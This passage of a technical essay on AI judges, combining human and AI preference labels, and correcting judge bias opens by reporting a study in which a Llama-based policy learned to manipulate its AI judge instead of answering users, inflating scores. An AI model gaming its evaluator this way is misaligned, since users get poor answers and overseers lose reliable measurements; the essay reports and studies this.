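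Other small judges reasoned before scoring. Policies trained with these scored very well with both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b, but their responses were bad. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B and found that it consistently manipulated the judge instead of doing what the user asked. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against this didn't solve the problem.

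A second judge, GPT-4.1, also missed the problem. On the creative writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, it preferred the policy's outputs to Gemini 2.0 Flash's 89.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model than the policy, scored 85.2%. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses, but the benchmark used different prompts and compared responses in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time.

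A judge's high agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training did not rule out problems in the policy trained on its scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning first reached 0.88, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge used to train the manipulative policy reached 0.86. Both figures were measured on ordinary responses, which were unlike the ones the two policies produced by the end of training.

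This is an extreme case. The scores rose sharply only late in long training runs, so shorter runs may stop before anything similar happens. But the case shows that two AI judges can agree on a very wrong verdict, and that reading a few dozen responses can reveal problems that don't show up in the scores.

### What an agreement rate guarantees

Developers often justify using an AI judge by citing its agreement with people, such as GPT-4's 85% agreement with MT-Bench's experts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how inaccurate a judge's scores can be despite such agreement. At 85% agreement, the judge is wrong on 15% of comparisons. If those errors all favor or all count against one policy, its measured win rate will be 15 points too high or too low.

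Suppose policy A's true win rate against a baseline is 60% and policy B's is 80%. A judge that matches the true preference in 85% of comparisons for each policy could measure 75% for A and 65% for B, reversing their order. With an agreement rate of $r$, the ranking is certain to be correct only when the true win rates differ by more than $2(1-r)$, which is 30 points here. Guaranteeing the correct order for two policies 2 points apart would require more than 99% agreement.

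That is the worst case. If the same judge erred equally often in both directions, A would score 57% and B 71%, which is the right order. But the errors may run in one direction when policy A was trained on the judge's labels and policy B on people's, and an agreement rate measured on other responses can't rule that out.

A judge can also penalize a policy for being better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and developers use its answers as the answer key. A model that gets that 80% right, plus another 5% that the judge got wrong, agrees with the judge 95% of the time. A stronger model that corrects the judge on 15% of the questions agrees with it only 85% of the time, so it gets a lower score.

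Dorner and colleagues also found serious errors with real models, which don't nest so neatly. They used Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were correct, as the answer key for the knowledge test MMLU. The resulting ranking of the top ten models was very different from the true one.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Developers can estimate a judge's bias by having people label a small part of the test, then subtract it. One such method is prediction-powered inference. If $\tilde s$ is the judge's verdict and $s$ the human one, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the corrected win rate is

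$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j-\tilde s_j\right),$$

where $N$ is the large number of comparisons that only the judge labels and $n$ is the small number that people label too.

Suppose an AI judge gives a policy a 70% win rate over 10,000 comparisons. On another 500 comparisons, which people also label, the policy's win rate is 72% by the judge's labels and 64% by the human labels. The judge's figure is eight points too high on those 500, and subtracting eight points from the original 70% gives a corrected win rate of 62%.

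The correction removes the bias on average, but the estimate of the bias has random error of its own. Dorner and colleagues proved that, however many AI verdicts a developer adds, they can't increase the effective number of human labels by more than a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. The proof covers every unbiased method that labels a random sample and treats the judge as a black box.

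For two evenly matched policies and a judge that errs equally in both directions, the limit depends only on the agreement rate.

| Agreement with people | Most that 500 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 65% | 549 |
| 75% | 667 |
| 85% | 980 |
| 95% | 2,632 |

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, or more exactly, when the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the model's score. The best possible correction then at most doubles the value of the human labels, so a test that needs 1,000 of them without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

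The gains in their experiments were usually smaller than that. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the factor came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it. On MMLU it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little.

The limit is less strict where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where developers have enough data to train a specialized judge. The limit also applies to human judges, since crowdworkers who often miss factual errors are biased judges of accuracy.

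Halving the number of human labels may not save much money on a single test. Cutting the labels exactly in half would have saved Dubois and colleagues about $120 per policy. The saving is larger when the labels must come from experts, or when a developer wants to evaluate dozens of versions.

### Assuming that the judge's errors have bounds

Some newer methods accept a small bias in exchange for less random error. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate how often a model's responses fail, for instance by being unsafe. They describe the judge by two rates, the share of real failures that it flags and the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. If these are $t$ and $f$, and the true failure rate is $\theta$, the judge flags a share of

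$$f + (t-f)\,\theta$$

of all responses. A judge with $t = 80\%$ and $f = 10\%$ that flags 24% of responses thus implies a true failure rate of 20%.

Estimates of $t$ and $f$ can be far off when there are few human labels. Shen and colleagues therefore use the human-labeled sample to calculate a plausible range for each rate, then find the failure rate that best fits all the data while keeping $t$ and $f$ within those ranges. The ranges narrow as human labels are added. If a range is too narrow to include the true value of $t$ or $f$, the estimated failure rate is biased.

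On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other correction methods. Handling confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30%. These gains are roughly equivalent to having 10% and 40% more human labels, and were largest when human labels were scarce.

Dorner and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to methods that allow bias. In theory, a developer who already knew a judge's exact error rates could far exceed it. With $\rho^2$ at one half and ten AI verdicts for every human label, each human label would be worth six, compared with 1.8 if the developer had to estimate the error rates from the same data.

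But nobody knows these rates in advance for a new policy, and training on a judge's labels can change them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-120b became far more likely to approve a bad response once a policy had learned to manipulate it. The human labels used for correction should therefore cover the new policy's responses, not those of the model it started from. Shen and colleagues tested their method mostly in easier conditions, such as Llama 3.3 70B judging the much weaker Alpaca 7B, so the gains may be smaller when the judge and the policy are equally capable.

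## Combining human and AI labels

Developers can mix human labels into a reward model's training data, use them to improve an AI judge before it labels anything, or use them to correct the judge's scores after an evaluation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats improving the judge and correcting its scores as complementary, since a better judge makes the correction more precise.

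| Method | What people do | What the AI judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Division by subject | Label pairs on some subjects | Labels pairs on the others |
| Pooling | Label one set of pairs | Labels the same set or another one |
| Selective checking | Label pairs that a model probably gets wrong | Labels the remaining pairs |
| Human examples | Label a small set | Sees similar human-labeled pairs in its prompt |
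| Judge training | Label a training set | Learns from it, then labels new pairs |

### Dividing the work by subject

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. This split is sensible because written principles cover much of what makes a response harmful, while helpfulness depends more on what a particular user wanted. It also fits the later results of Lee and colleagues, whose AI labels led to a clearly more harmless policy than human labels did but only tied with them on helpfulness. However, Bai and colleagues didn't test other splits, so their success doesn't show that this one is best.

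Dividing the labels doesn't settle how much each quality should count when they conflict. Suppose that when a full answer to a borderline request is compared with a refusal, the helpfulness labels favor the answer 90% of the time and the harmlessness labels favor the refusal 80% of the time. If the training data contains equal numbers of each, the reward model learns a 55% preference for the answer. With twice as many harmlessness labels, that preference falls to 43%, and best-of-n will pick the refusal. The policy's behavior on such requests can therefore depend on the relative sizes of the two datasets, which developers may have chosen based on cost.

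### Why pooling may not help

Lee and colleagues tried the simplest combination, pooling the two kinds of labels, on a summarization task. They trained one reward model on human labels and AI labels from PaLM 2 Large, and another on the human labels alone. Raters preferred the policy trained with pooled labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and the policy trained with human labels alone 74% of the time. After correction for length, the figures were 61% and 67%. When raters compared the two policies directly, they chose the pooled one 48% of the time. The researchers found no significant difference, so pooling may have had no effect or done slight harm.

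One likely reason is that the human dataset was already large, at about 92,000 pairs. More labels help most when the existing ones are too few to average out random errors. The policy trained only on human labels had also tied with the one trained only on AI labels on this task. If the two sets of labels contained much the same information, combining them would add little.

When annotators and the AI judge disagree, pooling their labels averages their preferences. If annotators choose a certain kind of summary 60% of the time and the judge chooses it 30% of the time, a reward model trained equally on both learns a 45% preference and ranks that kind of summary below the alternative. This improves the reward model only if the judge was right.

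Pooling has also disappointed on a larger scale. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared dozens of public preference datasets and trained one reward model on all of them combined. That model averaged 68.9 across benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. The paper also reports that, in early experiments, reward models trained on conflicting preferences tended to rely on superficial features such as formatting. That would make sense if the labels cancel out on content but agree on style. People and AI judges both tend to like long, formatted responses, so pooling their labels wouldn't remove that preference.

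Adding human labels to GPT-4's made UltraRM more accurate, but only on test sets from the same sources as the added labels. Lee and colleagues suggest two other combinations that they didn't test. Developers could train a policy on AI labels first and then collect human labels on its responses, or they could collect far more AI labels than human ones.

### The Skywork pipeline, step by step

*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines selective checking with human examples. The researchers started with 40 million public preference pairs from more than 40 sources, nearly all of which contain text written by language models. For each pair in the first stage, language models noted the task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a user would want, and wrote a short guideline for judging the pair. People who checked 500 of these notes agreed with the task category 96.2% of the time and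 rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average.

The pipeline keeps two sets of labels. Annotators provide "gold" labels, which are mainly for testing, and AI judges provide "silver" labels for training. The first stage repeats these steps eight times:

1. Train a reward model on the silver pairs, and keep the version that is most accurate on the gold pairs.
2. Find the gold pairs that this reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and retrieve similar pairs from the unverified pool.
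3. For each retrieved pair, find similar gold pairs and put up to eight of them in the judges' prompt, with their human labels.
4. Ask several AI judges for repeated verdicts, with the responses in random order, and combine the verdicts into a silver label.
5. Add the new AI labels to the silver set and any new human labels to the gold set.

The second step uses $p$, the probability that the reward model assigns to the human label. The number of similar pairs to retrieve is

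$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5,\\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5, \end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the reward model scores the response that annotators preferred 1.0 higher than the other. Then $p$ is 0.73, and $8 \times 0.27$ is about 2.2, so the pipeline retrieves three similar pairs. If the score were 1.0 lower instead, $p$ would be 0.27 and the pipeline would retrieve eight. The number doubles from four to eight as soon as the reward model's choice becomes wrong, which directs most of the labeling toward its mistakes.

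The search compares prompts and notes, not responses. It therefore finds pairs about similar tasks, which may or may not cause the same mistake.

After about a million pairs, the second stage continued without people. The researchers trained a separate "gold reward model" on only the human-verified pairs. They kept a pair from the rest of the pool if its existing label matched the prediction of the gold model and that of either the best first-stage reward model or the AI judges. The judges were needed only when the first-stage model's prediction didn't match the label, which saved a lot of computation. 26 million of the 40 million pairs remained.

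To test this filter, people labeled a sample of its decisions. They agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its reversals. The gold reward model, which was trained on human-verified pairs, reached 84% and 88% alone, so it accounted for most of the filter's accuracy. Two older reward models combined reached only 71% and 60%.

Human annotation took about nine months, at 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. That works out to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or less than half a percent of the final dataset.

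### What human work added

The researchers tested parts of the pipeline separately, but only in the first of its eight rounds, because repeating all eight would have taken too long. Filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with human labels raised it by 2.3. Adding similar human-labeled pairs to the judges' prompt raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using AI labels made without those pairs.

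In a second experiment, the researchers varied the help that annotators received.

| Help for annotators | Reward model score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| None, only the conversation and responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| AI-written notes and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators labeled a different set of pairs in each condition. Before the experiment, reward models trained on these three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the choice of pairs could easily explain the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that.

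Unaided people improved the reward model barely more than unaided AI judges did, and the large gains came from people working with AI tools. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that human curation is crucial. The judges were fairly weak by today's standards, and the researchers couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models on a large scale. A current judge working alone would probably improve the reward model by more than 0.1 points.

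Human guidance mattered more as the rounds continued. The researchers also tried swapping the winner and loser in pairs whose labels were rejected, instead of discarding those pairs.

| Training data after eight rounds | Rejected pairs discarded | Rejected labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered by judges and a reward model only | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Training on the original, unfiltered labels gave a score of 72.2. Reversing the rejected labels added four points when people had guided the filter, but only 0.3 when they hadn't. Reversed labels are as accurate as the filter's rejections. At 92% accuracy they are well worth training on, but at 57%, the accuracy of one older reward model, they are mostly noise. Reversed labels were also used to train the experimental reward model that beat the combined AI judges on most benchmarks.

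A filter like this can still remove useful pairs. If the gold reward model misjudges certain kinds of pairs, it will reject correct labels for them, and reversing those labels teaches the new reward model the same mistake. The researchers acknowledge that some of the discarded pairs were neither wrong nor useless.

### What "human label" means when annotators use AI

Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* could consult search engines and leading AI models but couldn't rely entirely on the models. For questions about code, they had an AI model run the program. For many objective pairs, an AI model had already marked each response as correct or incorrect before the annotator read it. The researchers still call this human annotation because a person made the final decision.

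How well that description fits depends on the kind of question. A label for whether a program works should match the facts, and an annotator who tests the program is more likely to be right than one who guesses. But a label for which reply has a better tone should record what people like, and an AI model's opinion may replace the preference the developer wanted to measure.

The project's subjective labels also reflect more than personal taste. For each pair, annotators followed guidelines that AI had written and people had checked and edited, instead of choosing the response they preferred. They prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. The researchers warn that this makes labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. In Coyne's terms, these annotators extended the developers' judgment rather than providing evidence of what the public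 wants.

AI assistance also makes it harder to use human labels as an independent check. Annotators working without AI tools matched the gold labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones, less often than AI judges guided by human examples did. But the gold labels came from annotators who had AI help, and several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, served both as annotators' tools and as judges. If an annotator accepts a wrong date from GPT-4o, the gold label will contain that error, and GPT-4o will be marked correct when it makes the same mistake as a judge. So the comparison probably overstates the judges' advantage over unaided people.

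Developers could record each annotator's choice both before and after showing an AI verdict, since some people in Zheng and colleagues' study were willing to change their choices after seeing GPT-4's judgments. Developers could then use the assisted label for questions of fact and the unassisted one for matters of taste.

### Training a judge on preference labels

People can also influence a judge by providing labels for it to learn from. The method of Mahan and colleagues, mentioned earlier, needs only ordinary preference pairs, because the judge writes its own explanations. Training makes those that lead to the labeled winner more probable relative to the others, using the loss

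$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(e_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(e_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l)}\right),$$

where $e_w$ is an explanation with the right verdict, $e_l$ is one with the wrong verdict, $\pi$ is the judge in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the judge before training. This is direct preference optimization applied to the judge's explanations instead of a chatbot's responses.

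In one example, a user asked for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response named a dolphin and a shark, while the other listed sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge chose the longer list because it was more detailed. The trained judge chose the shorter one because the user had asked for two species.

Training on the contrast between good and bad explanations was essential. A judge trained only to imitate the good ones matched held-out UltraFeedback labels about as often as the untrained judge, and 6.5 points less often than one trained with the method above. Many explanations may have counted as good by luck, since a judge that guesses will match half of the labels. The researchers also tried telling the model which response had won and asking it to explain why. Training on these explanations worked well on held-out pairs but made the judge worse than the untrained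 one on RewardBench. They suspect that the explanations were too unlike those the judge would have written itself.

A trained judge can also serve as a reward model. If it prefers a new response to a fixed reference response with probability $p$, the Bradley-Terry model implies a reward of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.39 for an 80% preference. Unlike an ordinary reward model, the judge can reason about unfamiliar problems. Training on math, code and logic pairs raised its accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions by over ten points, to 87.2%.

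The method allows human labels, but the main experiment used labels from GPT-4. Human labels contain more random disagreement, which would make more bad explanations look good.

### Making a few hundred labels go further

Training a judge this way took tens of thousands of labels, too many for a developer who wants to match a small community's preferences. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* starts from 500 labeled pairs. The researchers trained a probe like Mukherjee and Sitaram's to predict those labels from a language model's activations. They then used it to label up to 50,000 more pairs and trained a policy on the result.

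On Anthropic's human-labeled dialogues, the probe-trained policy did better than one trained directly on the 500 labels for four of the five models tested. With the largest, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the evaluating judge preferred the probe-trained policy 47.0% of the time and the directly trained one 28.6%. Direct training won for one of the five models when given 1,000 labels, and for all five when given 2,500. For most models, 500 labels used with the probe were therefore about as useful as 1,000 to 2,500 used directly.

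That saves a meaningful amount of labeling, but it falls far short of making 500 labels as useful as 50,000. The probe agreed with only about 60% of the human labels on these dialogues, and some of its mistakes are probably systematic. An AI judge also did most of the scoring, although a test with four annotators and 250 pairs of responses had results in the same direction.

Collecting new human labels is most justified when AI judges don't share a group's preferences. The same study examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people with diverse cultural backgrounds. In a model that had only been pretrained, activations for preferred and rejected responses differed visibly, but the difference shrank or disappeared after the usual alignment training. This suggests that a chatbot trained on mainstream preferences may be a poor judge of other people's preferences, though the evidence comes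 from small models.

*Calibration* uses even fewer labels, but it solves a smaller problem. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, adjusted a judge's stated probability $p$ with two fitted numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$p' = \sigma\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right).$$

If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0, a judge's 95% becomes 81%. About a hundred labels were enough to fit $a$ and $b$ well. The labels recorded whether math answers were correct, so the experiment doesn't test human preferences. Training a small model with the calibrated judge as the reward raised its accuracy on a math test from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the answer key was used instead. A random reward added less than a percentage point. The researchers work for the company that built the judge.

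For preference pairs, the same adjustment could make soft labels more accurate, so that a label of 0.8 meant an 80% chance that people would agree. But $b$ would have to be zero, because the result shouldn't depend on which response is called A. If $a$ is positive, the adjustment then never changes which response wins, so it can't correct a judge that systematically prefers the wrong one. The adjustment may also fail on new kinds of prompts. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained on harder problems, the judge's average estimate that an answer was correct was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were.

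Correcting the judge's preferences, and not just its confidence, requires a richer model. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses many AI comparisons and a few human ones to rank a fixed set of items. The method first removes each judge's position bias and finds a few patterns that explain how the judges score the items. It then uses the human labels to determine how much weight each pattern gets. With 101 items and three patterns, it has to estimate only three numbers from the human labels instead of 100.

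The saving comes at the price of some error if no mixture of the patterns matches what people prefer. Cai and colleagues show that relying on the judges' patterns is better than using human labels alone roughly as long as

$$n\,\Delta < \frac{N-1-d}{2},$$

where $n$ is the number of human comparisons, $N$ the number of items, $d$ the number of patterns, and $\Delta$ the average extra loss caused by the mismatch. If $\Delta$ is 0.02 in the example, the judges' patterns help until there are about 2,400 human comparisons. After that, the human labels are better on their own. The method therefore lets the weight on the AI comparisons vary with the evidence. It ranks known items and can't score new responses as a reward model does, but a similar trade-off probably applies to reward models: AI labels are most useful as a starting point when human labels are scarce.

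### When a human label is worth its price

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a label comparing two summaries cost $0.06 from an AI and $0.67 from a human. The AI figure covers two calls to the judge at GPT-4's prices, each with about 830 tokens of input and 61 of output. The human figure is based on the Google annotation service's price of about $0.11 per 50 words and an average of 304 words for a post and two summaries.

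By Lambert's 2026 figures, an AI label costs less than a cent and a human label costs a dollar or more, so human labels have gone from about 11 times the price of AI labels to at least 100 times. Both prices vary a lot. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts its human labels at $0.10 to $0.70 each, although some of the researchers labeled pairs without pay. AI labels cost more when the judge reasons at length. Writing 2,000 tokens per call instead of 61 would have raised the 2023 price to about $0.29.

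Whether a human label is worth a hundred AI labels depends on the AI judge's mistakes. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure which of two kinds of response is better, and decides by majority vote over similar pairs. Suppose also that annotators are right 75% of the time and all errors are random. The table uses 2026 prices of $1 per human label and $0.01 per AI label.

| Labeler | Labels needed | Cost in 2023 | Cost in 2026 |
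|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators, right 75% of the time | 9 | $6.03 | $9.00 |
| Judge, right 75% of the time | 9 | $0.54 | $0.09 |
| Judge, right 60% of the time | 65 | $3.90 | $0.65 |
| Judge, right 55% of the time | About 270 | $16.20 | $2.70 |
| Judge, right 45% of the time | No number is enough | – | – |

In 2023, human labels were the better value when the AI judge was right less than about 58% of the time. At 2026 prices, that threshold has fallen to about 53%. Cheaper AI labels have therefore made human labels a poor way to reduce random error. The last row is unchanged because averaging can't correct a judge that is usually wrong.

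A developer should therefore use human labels to find and replace the judge's systematic errors. Suppose the budget is $10,000 and the prompts fall into 20 equally common kinds. The judge is right 80% of the time on 18 of them but only 40% of the time on the other two. The whole budget would buy a million AI labels, but the reward model's accuracy could not exceed 90%, because it would learn the wrong preference on two kinds of prompt.

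The developer could instead start with 100 human labels for each kind of prompt, which costs $2,000. If the annotators' errors are unrelated to the judge's, the annotators and the judge will agree on about 65% of pairs where the judge is good and 45% where it is bad. With 100 labels, each rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the developer should be able to identify the two kinds where the judge is bad. The developer could then buy 7,000 more human labels for those two kinds and 100,000 AI labels for the other 18. The total is still $10,000, but the labels are now mostly correct for every kind of prompt.

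This calculation may undervalue human labels, because it counts each one toward either testing or training, but not both. In the Skywork pipeline, the same gold label can test the reward model, guide the search for difficult pairs and serve as an example in many of the judges' prompts. The paper's budget example therefore spends half of $50,000 on 50,000 human labels, and the other half would buy 500,000 AI labels guided by them.

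The audit can also miss errors that annotators and the judge share. If both favor confident wording, they will agree on pairs where both are wrong. More labels from the same annotators won't reveal these errors, so part of the budget should go to experts who have time to check the answers.
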